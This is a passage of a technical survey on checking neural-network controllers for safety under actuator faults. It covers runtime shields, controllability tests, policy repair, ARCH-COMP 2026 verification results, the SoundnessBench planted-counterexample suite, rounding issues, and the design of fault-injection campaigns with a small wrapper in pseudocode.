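If the unsafe states in the one-variable example are those with |x| > 1, E(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. Each step multiplies x² by (1.2 − 0.5λ)², which is at most 1 for every λ from 0.4 to 1. This one function proves safety for all of those faults, whether or not λ changes during the run.

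Finding such a function for a neural network is difficult. Zhu and colleagues instead create a simple program that imitates the network, and verify the program:

1. Search for a linear formula whose commands resemble the network's in simulated runs. For one pendulum, the result was a = −12.05η − 5.87ω, where a is the command, η the angle and ω the angular velocity.
2. Use a solver to look for a polynomial E that proves the formula safe.
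3. If the solver finds none, try again with a smaller set of starting states. Add more formulas until their invariants cover every starting state.

The network still controls the machine, but the program serves as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's command would produce. If that state lies outside the invariant, the program's command replaces the network's.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, each in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. Seven of the networks never failed. The other eight had between 8 and 371 failures each, and the shields prevented all of them. The table shows four of the eight.

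| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Shield interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Even on the oscillator, the shield replaced fewer than 2% of the network's commands. Keeping the network also improved performance on the cart-pole, where the shielded network took an average of 681 steps to reach a steady state and the program alone took 1,913.

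The method allows a bounded disturbance d in the plant's equation, ẋ = f(x, u) + d. In a lane-keeping task, d represents the curvature of the road, but it could also represent an actuator bias or a moderate loss of force. The method assumes that fitting normal distributions to data gives accurate bounds on d. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so these bounds are weaker evidence than a physical limit on the fault.

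None of the 15 systems had an explicit actuator fault, but a further experiment came close. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained on one pendulum and used it on another that was 0.3 kilograms heavier. For an ideal pendulum of length l with all its mass m at the tip, the angular acceleration is

(g/l) sin η + a/(ml²).

The extra mass reduces the effect of the torque a but leaves the effect of gravity unchanged, exactly as a weakened motor would. If the original mass was 1 kilogram, the change is equivalent to λ = 0.77. The unshielded network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield, which took 581 seconds to create, prevented these failures.

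Zhu and colleagues built this shield for the new mass, which corresponds to a fault of known size. A shield for an unknown fault would need a proof that covers the whole range of faults. The shield would also send its commands through the same faulty actuator as the network. If the fault is worse than the model allows, the shield's prediction may be wrong and its correction too weak.

### Could any controller cope?

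Some faults are so severe that no controller could compensate for them. Bouvier and Ornik give a test for linear systems that have lost control authority over some of their actuators. The plant again obeys ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw, where w contains the lost inputs.

The test depends on how much force remains after the working actuators cancel the force from the lost ones. Let Z be the set of net pushes that the controller can produce for every possible w. A push z belongs to Z if the working actuators can produce z − Cw for each of those w. For the one-variable system ẋ = ax + bu + cw, with b and c positive, Z is the range from −(b − c) to b − c. If c is greater than b, the lost actuator is stronger than the working one and Z is empty.

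Bouvier and Ornik prove that some controller can bring the system to the origin from every starting state, whatever w does, if and only if three conditions hold:

- The pushes in Z can influence every state variable, either directly or through the plant's own motion. Formally, the matrix [G, AG, …, Aⁿ⁻¹G] has rank n, where n is the number of state variables and the columns of G are a basis for the space that Z spans.
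- No eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, so the plant doesn't run away exponentially by itself.
- No real eigenvector v of the transpose of A satisfies v·z ≤ 0 for every z in Z. Such a vector would mark a direction in which the controller can't push.

In the one-variable case, these conditions reduce to b > c and a ≤ 0. For the controller to reach every target state, not only the origin, every eigenvalue must have a real part of zero.

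The eigenvalue condition is strict because it covers starting states at any distance from the origin. If a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the net push is at most 2, so the controller can recover only if x is within 2 of zero. An upright pendulum fails the eigenvalue condition even with healthy actuators, although a controller can balance it from small angles.

Bouvier and Ornik applied the theory to a linear model of a fighter jet. The working actuators could cancel the effect of losing any single actuator except either of the two that direct the engine's thrust. The jet still failed the full test because of its eigenvalues, so the researchers computed which nearby states it could reach after losing control of one wing surface, the right outboard elevon. Within 0.2 seconds, the jet could reach a roll rate of at least 0.42 radians per second in either direction at zero roll angle.

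Passing the test shows that a suitable controller exists, but not that the learned policy is one. The policy may respond badly to the measurements of w, even if it receives them as the theorem assumes. The theorem also covers only reaching a target, not avoiding dangerous states along the way, which Bouvier and Ornik leave to future work.

Failing the test also doesn't always mean that the system will become unsafe. In the system ẋ = −x + u + 2w, the lost actuator is twice as strong as the working one, so no controller can hold x at zero. But a controller that pushes against w can keep x between −1 and 1 if it starts there, which is safe if the safety limit is 1.5. The verifier still has to check whether the learned policy keeps x within that limit.

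### Using a failed proof to repair the policy

If the verifier can't prove a policy safe, engineers could retrain it, but retraining may introduce new failures elsewhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to change only part of the policy. Their method, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and issue one fixed action in each.

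The verifier computes reachable sets until it finds a cell where the policy's action might lead to failure. ReachECO then tries other actions in that cell. If none works, it moves back one step and looks for a change that keeps the system safe for one step longer. This is necessary when, for example, a car is already too close to the vehicle ahead and should have braked earlier. A solver then combines the changes so that each cell has only one action, and verification continues with the repaired policy.

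Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model over the stated horizon. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the search always ends, though it may end with "unknown". In an adaptive cruise control task, they specified only collisions as unsafe. ReachECO repaired all five test controllers in an average of 19 seconds and proved them safe for unlimited time. The repairs changed about 13% of the controllers' behaviour.

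On a car navigation task, the original controller didn't fail in any of 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited several of the changed regions. The original controller may have had rare failures there, or it may have been safe but the over-approximation was too coarse to prove it.

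These experiments did not include actuator faults, and the systems had few state variables. But ReachECO only requires the verifier to compute a set that contains every possible next state, so this set could also include the states that faults within a given range could produce.

In the one-variable example, the policy u = −0.5x fails if λ can fall to 0.3, because the state can then grow by 5% per step. Such a repair might change the policy to u = −0.8x, which multiplies the state by a factor between 0.4 and 0.96 at each step, so the state shrinks under every fault in the wider range. If the range also includes a permanently dead motor, no repair can work, because the factor for that fault is 1.2 under every policy.

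## What do small control tasks show about a verification tool?

Researchers often test verification tools on the pendulum and the cart-pole because other people can check the results. Both plants have short, well-understood equations, with two state variables for the pendulum and four for the cart-pole. A simulated run takes a fraction of a second, so if a tool reports that a controller is safe, anyone can simulate thousands of runs and look for one that fails. A failing run shows that the tool is wrong or that it analysed a different model of the plant.

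### The pendulum as a test

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the pendulum's equation as

θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ̇)/(mL²).

Here θ is the angle from upright, and θ̇ and θ̈ are the angular velocity and acceleration. The motor applies a torque T to a massless beam of length L, which has a ball of mass m at its end. Gravity is g and friction is c. The task sets m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, which gives

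θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

Gravity pulls the pendulum further from upright, and the motor has to push it back.

A neural network controls a pendulum by setting a new torque every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright (57 to 67 degrees), with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. The controller must keep the angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start.

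### The 2026 competition

This pendulum is one of 12 tasks in the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous systems. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. All ran on the same server, so their times are comparable. Each tool could prove a requirement, find a violation or return "unknown". The table shows the results of three of them on six of the tasks.

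| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proved for a smaller starting region, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
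| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, has results for only five of the 12 tasks. It proved the robust navigation controller safe in 33 seconds.

Some of the proofs cover much less than the task requires. CORA verified the cart-pole controller only after its team cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. JuliaReach could not verify the full quadrotor task, but it succeeded when its team cut the six starting ranges to 1% of their width, which leaves one trillionth of the volume.

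### Why four variables can be harder than twelve

CORA proved the full quadrotor task, which has 12 state variables, seven times faster than its own reduced version of the cart-pole task. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole is hard because the network and the plant interact so often. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and each of these 500 steps can add over-approximation. If the computed set of reachable states widened by 1% per step, it would be 1.2 times as wide after 20 steps and 145 times as wide after 500.

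The cart-pole requirement is also strict. The pole starts up to 0.1 radians from upright and has to stay within 0.001 radians of upright from 8 to 10 seconds. The cart's position has to settle just as precisely. The verifier's set must therefore shrink to a hundredth of its starting width in these variables, even though each step adds error. Gymnasium's version of the task only requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees, or about 0.2 radians.

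Spacecraft docking is hard for a different reason. Its plant is linear and its network has only two hidden layers, yet no tool has solved the task. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety requirement, which is nonlinear. The spacecraft's speed v must obey

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054d,

where d is its distance from the target. Both v and d are square roots of sums of squares, so the limit is a curved surface in the four state variables.

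The starting region also comes close to the speed limit. At the nearest permitted position, d is about 99 and the limit is 0.403. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, less than 2% below that limit, so even a small over-approximation can cross it. JuliaReach's team proved the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities. But CORA's computed set grew very large even though its simulated runs appeared stable, so the curved limit may not be the only obstacle.

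### How training affects the proof

The navigation task has two controllers, one standard and one robust, so that researchers can compare training methods. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, but CORA needed about 180 times as long for one as for the other. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard controller and only 25 for the robust one.

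Standard reinforcement learning produced the slower controller. For the other, the researchers used set-based training, which passes whole sets of possible states through the network instead of single states. Wendl, Koller and colleagues explain in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the method penalises large sets of outputs. A network trained this way gives similar commands for similar states, so the verifier carries less uncertainty into the next step. Wendl and colleagues could verify such networks for input errors up to nine times larger than with standard training.

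The choice of reward can matter just as much. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) trained networks on the same pendulum with two rewards. The first penalised only leaving the safe region, which extended 90 degrees to either side of upright. The second also gave a bonus whenever the pendulum moved faster than 0.1 radians per second. For each reward, they derived 50 linear controllers that imitated the network and tried to verify them with Zhu and colleagues' tool. It proved 35 of the 50 controllers safe for the first reward and none for the second.

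Some of the 50 controllers in the second group may have been safe despite the missing proofs. The plant, the safety requirement and the tool were the same for both groups, so the difference in results must come from training. A success rate on "the pendulum" therefore means little unless we know what the controllers learned to do.

The form of the policy also affects verification. Neural network verifiers were much slower in 2018 than they are now. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) avoided them by training decision trees to imitate neural networks. Their cart-pole policy had to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to the right. A tree with one test and two possible commands achieved the maximum reward of 200. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up.

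That proof covers only ten steps, so a verified policy can still fail later in the run. It also replaces the cart-pole's equations with a linear approximation, which is accurate when the pole is nearly upright.

Bastani and colleagues also found that a perfect reward did not guarantee that the system would settle at its target, a property called stability. A second cart-pole policy kept the pole up in every test, but neither the tree nor the original network was stable. The researchers then trained a new tree to imitate a conventional controller designed for stability. Using a more accurate polynomial approximation of the plant, they proved the new tree stable from every state within 0.03 of the target in each variable.

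Their third example was a simplified version of the video game Pong. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. Because the game and the tree were so small, the researchers could see which decision was wrong and correct it with an added rule. The verifier then proved that the repaired policy never loses.

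### When tools disagree

Running several tools on the same small task can also reveal hidden assumptions. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe in the 2026 competition, but immrax found a violation. In its simulation, a pendulum that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

The results differ because immrax analyses a different closed loop. The task's controller measures the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant in between, but immrax only supports continuous feedback, in which the network updates the torque at every instant. Both results can be correct because they apply to different models. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) described the same disagreement a year earlier in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

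Most digital controllers hold their commands between updates, so the other three tools' model is usually closer to real hardware. Still, the disagreement shows that a timing change of at most 0.05 seconds can determine whether this controller meets its requirement. A motor that responds one update late changes the timing by just as much, so the proof for the fault-free pendulum may well not hold with that fault.

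The 2025 report lists a second disagreement, on a task that involves controlling a rigid body's orientation. The 2026 results for this task are unclear because immrax found a violation according to the report's table but proved the requirement according to its text.

Violations are easier to compare than proofs because anyone can simulate the failing run. The double pendulum has a second controller with a stricter requirement, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that it violates that requirement. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach used the same starting state, with every variable at its highest permitted value of 1.3.

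Tools that agree on a proof may still share a mistake. For example, CROWN-Reach and immrax both use the CROWN method to bound the network, and every tool uses the organisers' equations. The printed cart-pole equations contain an error that no comparison of tools would detect. The pole's centre of mass is 0.41 metres from the joint, and its mass is 0.08 kilograms. Its moment of inertia, which measures how strongly it resists turning, must then be at least 0.08 × 0.41², or about 0.0134 kg·m². The report lists 0.0105, so a mathematically correct proof for these equations would describe a pole that falls faster than any real pole with that mass and centre of mass could.

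### Planted counterexamples

Simulation can expose a false proof only if it finds a failing run, and some failures are very rare. Comparing tools has the same weakness. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a violation, the result might be a real advance or an error caused by a bug in the tool.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023, a competition for tools that check neural networks without a plant. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of one benchmark, and no competitor found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

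To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built networks with known, hidden counterexamples. They trained each network towards two conflicting goals:

- At certain chosen inputs, the network should give the wrong answer.
- Everywhere else nearby, it should resist the searches that verifiers commonly use to find counterexamples.

The researchers limited how strongly the network preferred each wrong answer, because a strong preference made the planted counterexample easier to find. They then ran a more powerful search and discarded every counterexample it found. They also added instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every instance was unsafe.

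The resulting suite, SoundnessBench, has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that claims to have proved any of these 206 instances must have a bug. The suite revealed bugs in three leading tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A version of it is now part of VNN-COMP. In the 2025 edition, every instance had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

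A suite with only unsafe instances can't show whether a tool proves true requirements. VNN-COMP also has a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns 100 logic puzzles into neural networks. The organisers know which 50 puzzles have a solution. A solution to a puzzle is a counterexample for its network, so the correct answer is "unsafe" for those 50 networks and "safe" for the rest.

Incorrect results are still common among verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list eight of 13 tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances and had one such result. CORA also had one. Because a wrong answer is serious, the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for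 an incorrect one.

These benchmarks test the analysis of a network, not of a closed loop. A tool could pass all of them and still have a bug in the code that propagates sets through the plant's equations. That code also has to represent actuator faults, so it needs its own tests with known answers.

### Rounding errors

Even a bug-free algorithm can give a wrong answer because computers store most numbers approximately. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program would wrongly report that the sum exceeds a limit of 0.3. Rounding can also hide a real violation. The same arithmetic rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so this value appears to meet a limit of 1.

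Verifiers can protect their proofs from rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The computed range is then slightly wider but contains the exact answer. Simulations usually don't round this way, so when CORA's simulations find a violation, CORA recomputes that run with sets before reporting the failure. JuliaReach also uses sets to check its counterexamples.

Rounding makes it hard to judge verification competitions. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a tiny amount. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another found a counterexample that was valid only because of this tolerance, and both answers would count as correct.

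The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the requirement, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against the other tools. Using a fixed version makes the judgement repeatable, but the software rounds its numbers, so some borderline cases have no definitive answer.

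Rounding can have larger effects in a closed loop. Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes left if one score is higher than another and right otherwise. If the two scores are almost equal, a rounding error of one part in ten million can reverse the push and change the rest of the run. A verifier that analyses the exact network would then follow a different run from the one the controller's computer produces. To cover both runs, the verifier can treat both commands as possible whenever the scores are closer than the largest rounding error.

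### How close do the tasks come to actuator faults?

None of the 12 ARCH-COMP tasks models an actuator fault. The unicycle task comes closest in form, because it adds an unknown error w to the commanded acceleration. But w is at most 0.0001, so over the task's 10 seconds it could change the speed by only 0.001, even if the controller never corrected it. The goal region includes speeds within 0.3 of zero.

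VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, provides a more realistic example. Its networks advise the pilot to climb or descend, and for several advisories the pilot may accelerate at g/3, 7g/24 or g/4. These are 100%, 87.5% and 75% of the strongest response, as if an actuator had lost up to a quarter of its effectiveness.

The result can depend on which response the pilot chooses. For an aircraft that starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft meets the requirement if the pilot always chooses the middle response, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the response that brings the two aircraft closer together.

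The original requirement covers every possible sequence of responses, which means up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences when there are three choices in each of ten steps. The organisers let tools check a single fixed rule instead, because some tools can't handle all the combinations efficiently. Even a proof for the rule that always chooses the response that looks worst at the moment doesn't fully cover the requirement, because those choices may not produce the worst sequence overall. A verifier for intermittent actuator faults would face the same problem.

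Xiong and Jagannathan also vary actuator strength, although they don't describe this as a fault. They build large test systems by combining several copies of a small one, and scale each copy's actions by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05. But the verifier receives the exact factors, so its proof covers a known change in strength rather than a range of possible faults.

The ARCH-COMP tasks are also an imperfect sample of learned controllers. Sasaki and colleagues describe reinforcement learning only for the docking and navigation tasks. The networks for the single pendulum, the double pendulum and the airplane learned by behaviour cloning, which means imitating another controller's decisions. Several others learned from conventional controllers in a similar way. The docking controller remains unverified, and CORA spent longer on the standard navigation controller than on any other task.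 Two tasks are too few to show that controllers trained by reinforcement learning are harder to verify, but good results on imitation-trained networks may not carry over to them.

### Adding a fault to the pendulum

The pendulum needs only a small change to represent a weakened motor:

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8λT,

where λ is the fraction of the commanded torque that the motor delivers. If λ is unknown but constant, we can add it to the plant as a third state variable that never changes and that starts, for example, anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The network still receives only the angle and the angular velocity. A tool that handles nonlinear plants can analyse this version without new theory.

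The JuliaReach team used the same approach for the unicycle, treating its unknown error as a constant with an uncertain value. Their proof therefore doesn't cover an error that changes during the run.

Among other faults, a delay of one update adds the previous torque as a state variable, and a motor stuck at torque c changes the equation to θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8c.

The requirement may need to change as well, because some faults make it impossible to meet. If the motor is dead (λ = 0), gravity is the only force. The pendulum starts at least 1 radian from upright and never moves towards it, so it can't meet the requirement from any starting state.

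Weaker faults can make the task impossible too. From the largest starting angle and speed, a constant torque of about 0.5 against the lean is just enough to bring the pendulum to 1 radian in half a second. If the motor never delivers that much, no controller can succeed from this state. If the network never commands more than 0.6, any constant λ below about 0.84 therefore guarantees a failure.

These calculations give known answers, which tests of closed-loop verifiers need. A tool that reports a proof of this requirement for every λ between 0 and 1 has a bug. A range that starts just below the value at which failure becomes certain is a harder test, because only a few combinations of fault and starting state fail. Random simulations could easily miss these combinations, as they miss the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

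### What success on a small task establishes

A successful proof shows that a tool can follow a particular closed loop accurately enough, for the stated starting region and horizon. The proof may have taken considerable expert effort. CORA's team tuned its settings for every task, and JuliaReach's team chose different error tolerances and ways of dividing the starting region. The tasks were the same as in 2025, so the teams had at least a year to find settings that work. Engineers with a new controller would have to search for settings again.

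Success on small tasks also doesn't show how large a system the tool can handle. The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, and the number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Xiong and Jagannathan verified a helicopter model with 896 state variables in under an hour on average, but it consisted of 32 independent copies of a 28-variable model, and both the plant and the verified controllers were linear. Most tools have failed on the four-variable cart-pole, which has a nonlinear plant and a neural network controller.

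A proof for a healthy machine shows little about the same machine with a fault, but a failed attempt at that proof is more informative. Any proof that covers every λ between 0.8 and 1 also covers the healthy motor, for which λ = 1, so a tool that can't prove the healthy case can't prove the wider one with the same method and settings. None of the four tools proved the full cart-pole task in 2026, so they would have to do better on the healthy cart-pole before they could prove the same requirement for a range of faults.

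## How are faults injected, and what do the counts prove?

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault during a test and recording what the system does. Engineers can use it on controllers that no proof tool can handle, but it produces a count of failures rather than a proof.

### From fault-tolerant computers to cars

Fault injection comes from dependability engineering, which deals with systems that must keep working when parts break. The backup mechanisms in such a system do nothing until a fault occurs, and natural faults may take years to appear. In *Fault Injection for Dependability Validation* (1990), Arlat, Aguera and colleagues therefore physically injected faults into prototypes of fault-tolerant computers.

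*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a series of tests by four sets: the faults injected, the system's activity at the time, the readouts collected, and the measures calculated from them. For a learned controller, these could be the actuator faults, the tasks and starting states, the logged states and commands, and the failure rate.

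They also distinguish finding design errors from forecasting how often the system will fail. Engineers can learn about design errors from any run that fails, however unlikely its fault, but to forecast the failure rate they have to sample faults and activities in the proportions they expect in service.

Carmakers use fault injection under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for production road vehicles. The 2018 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and grades the necessary precautions from A to D, with D the strictest. According to *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, the first edition highly recommends system-level fault injection for grades C and D because normal driving never triggers some safety measures. But Piper, Winter and colleagues find in *On the Effective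 Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR* that the standard gives very limited guidance on designing and running the experiments.

A learned controller also falls under a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers the parts of the vehicle function that don't use AI, such as an electric actuator.

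### Designing a campaign

A campaign is a planned series of fault injection runs. Each run needs six settings, shown here for a small aircraft.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Actuator | left aileron |
| Fault type | stuck |
| Severity | at 25% of full deflection |
| Onset | 12 seconds into the flight |
| Duration | until the end of the run |
| Random seed | 4071 |

The seed is a number that fixes every random choice in the simulation, such as the starting state and the wind. By reusing it, testers can fly the same flight with and without the fault. If only the faulty flight breaks a safety limit, the fault caused the violation. If both do, the policy was already unsafe in those conditions. The code that injects faults needs its own random number generator, because drawing numbers from the simulator's generator would also change the wind.

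Marquis and Farhood tested their aircraft policies in sets of 1,000 episodes. They picked one actuator at random, made it stick at a random time, and drew its position from nine values between −0.5 and 0.5 of full deflection. Some of these values lay between those used in training, to test whether the policy could interpolate. In another set, the faulty surface moved irregularly around a fixed position for 1 to 10 seconds, which never happened in training. *CAPABLE* (2026), a study of robot arms with faulty joints, similarly makes some joints fail only during evaluation.

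A fault can also be too severe to show which policies are better. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid collapsed almost at once under every policy when all its actuators were faulted, so the paper limits its main faults to the hips, knees and ankles. Testing every combination of faulted actuators is rarely possible. The standard humanoid in Gymnasium has 17 actuators, which gives 131,071 combinations, even without varying the fault type or onset.

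### A wrapper that injects faults

In a simulation, the simplest way to inject an actuator fault is a wrapper, a piece of code that sits between the policy and the simulator. It receives each command, changes it if a fault is active, and passes on the result. This pseudocode handles a weakened or stuck actuator with index i:

```
step(command):
    action = clip(command, -limit, limit)

    if onset <= t < onset + duration:
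        if fault == "weak":   action[i] = lambda * action[i]
        if fault == "stuck":  action[i] = c

    state, reward = simulator.step(action)
    record(t, command, action, state, is_unsafe(state))
    t = t + 1
    return state, reward
```

The function "clip" limits each command to the actuator's range. For the fault-free run, the tester sets the onset later than the end of the episode. The wrapper can weaken the motor of Gymnasium's pendulum, which accepts any torque between −2 and 2. It can't weaken a push on Gymnasium's cart-pole, which accepts only "left" and "right", so the tester must reduce the force inside the simulator.

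### Mistakes that spoil a campaign

The wrapper has to clip the command before it applies the fault. Suppose a pendulum policy commands a torque of 4 from a motor that is limited to 2 and has lost half its effectiveness. Clipping reduces the command to 2, and the weakened motor delivers 1. If the wrapper halves the command first, the result is already within the limit, so the motor delivers its full torque of 2 despite the fault. If the fault adds a bias, the wrapper has to clip again after adding it, because a biased motor still can't exceed its range.

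Some policies also receive a record of recent actions, which must match what the real machine would provide. If the machine measures the torque its motors deliver but the simulation gives the policy the commanded torque, the record always describes a healthy motor, and the policy can't use it to detect the fault. If the machine has no such sensor, giving the policy the executed action in simulation reveals a fault that it would have to infer on the real machine. In *FT-WBC*, a network estimates which of the robot's leg joints are faulty, but for the first 3,000 rounds of training the policy receives the true fault locations instead. A tester who left that setting on would overestimate the robot's performance.

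Reward is a poor measure of safety violations. A robot can drop an object, pick it up again and still earn the full reward for delivering it. Average error can also hide a violation, so Marquis and Farhood report the largest path error in each episode as well as the mean. Arlat and Moraes warn in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments* that experimenters often judge a run from one viewpoint or by the first event they observe.

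A campaign that starts every fault at time zero tests the machine only in its starting conditions. Abboush and colleagues delayed the accelerator pedal signal in a simulated car. The car tolerated the delay during the first 120 seconds, but its engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. This was a sensor fault, but the timing of an actuator fault matters for the same reason. For example, a stuck aileron may be harmless in level flight but dangerous in a steep turn.

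Runs can also end too early. Arlat and colleagues point out that if nothing happens before the observation period ends, the tester doesn't know whether something would have happened later. Some injected faults also have no effect, such as a weak motor that never receives a command. Counting either kind of run as a success makes the controller look better than it is.

### EAST

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built a testing framework that deals with several of these problems. They tested simulated two-armed robots on six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other. The two policies, ACT and RDT, learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the testing method doesn't depend on how a policy was trained.

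They write a test candidate as

η = (u, c, ω, θ, z).

Here u is the pair of task and policy, c the type of safety problem, ω the kind of fault, θ its settings and z the random seeds. For example, u could be the block handover with ACT, c losing hold of the block, ω a false command to the gripper, and θ which command is sent and when.

EAST injects eight kinds of fault. Two affect commands on their way to the robot, one by overriding a gripper command and the other by delaying the commands to an arm. The rest change camera images, instructions, objects or the timing of a handover. The framework saves every test before the campaign begins and never uses earlier results to choose later tests. After each run, it checks the logs to confirm that the fault took effect and assigns the run one of six outcomes.

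| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The simulator or computer broke down |
| Invalid test | The logs can't confirm the fault or the result |
| No trigger | The run never reached the situation the fault was meant to create |
| Ordinary failure | The robot failed the task without breaking a safety rule |
| Defended | The robot met the dangerous situation and stayed safe |
| Safety failure | The robot met the dangerous situation and broke a safety rule |

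The results for the two command faults show why these distinctions matter.

| | Gripper command overridden | Arm commands delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Robot met the dangerous situation | 103 | 163 |
| Safety failures | 76 | 68 |
| Safety failures as a share of all runs | 38% | 34% |
| Safety failures as a share of runs that met the situation | 74% | 42% |

The gripper fault was far more dangerous than the other once the robot reached the situation that fault was meant to disturb. Dividing by all runs makes the two faults look about equally harmful.

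In the main comparison, EAST made 600 attempts and obtained 515 valid tests. Of these, 182 ended in a safety failure, and in 82 the robot broke a safety rule but still completed its task. In one such run, the robot released a container too far from the centre of a plate but then completed the placement, so a test that checked only the final result would have recorded a success.

None of the 600 fault-free runs counted as a safety failure. This comparison may be weaker than it looks, because a run counts as a safety failure only if the robot met an injected danger, and fault-free runs contain none. Five of the eight faults, including ones as different as a shortened instruction and a delayed arm, each had 67 or 68 safety failures in 200 runs. This similarity might mean that some of the violations came from the policies' ordinary behaviour. Applying the safety rules alone to fault-free runs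 with the same seeds could show whether they did.

The choice of tests also affects the failure rate. A simple rule for choosing faults produced safety failures in 41% of valid tests of the same policies, compared with 35% for EAST. But the rule covered only 12 of the 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault, while EAST generated tests for all 74 and obtained valid results for 63. Random selection among permitted faults covered fewer combinations than EAST but found more distinct kinds of safety failure (39 versus 27).

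### Tests written by language models

Preparing a fault-injection campaign takes a lot of manual work, and researchers have begun to automate part of it with language models. Abboush and colleagues started from 134 written safety requirements for cars. One example requires the car to slow down in an emergency procedure and switch on its hazard lights if the throttle and brake actuators fail together. The model first classifies a requirement as concerning sensors or actuators, then lists the components where faults should be injected.

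The best model, GPT-4o, sorted 90% of the requirements correctly. Labelling every requirement "sensor" would have scored 72%, since 97 of the 134 concern sensors. GPT-4o then chose the right components for about 96% of the sensor requirements. The researchers define three actuator faults (stuck, delayed and lost commands), but they evaluated test generation only for sensors. An engineer still had to choose when each fault begins.

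*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) trains a language model to write complete driving scenarios that contain faults. Without this training, 68% of the model's programs for one driving system compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. Training raised the usable share to about 89%. The faults were in cameras and computer chips, not actuators.

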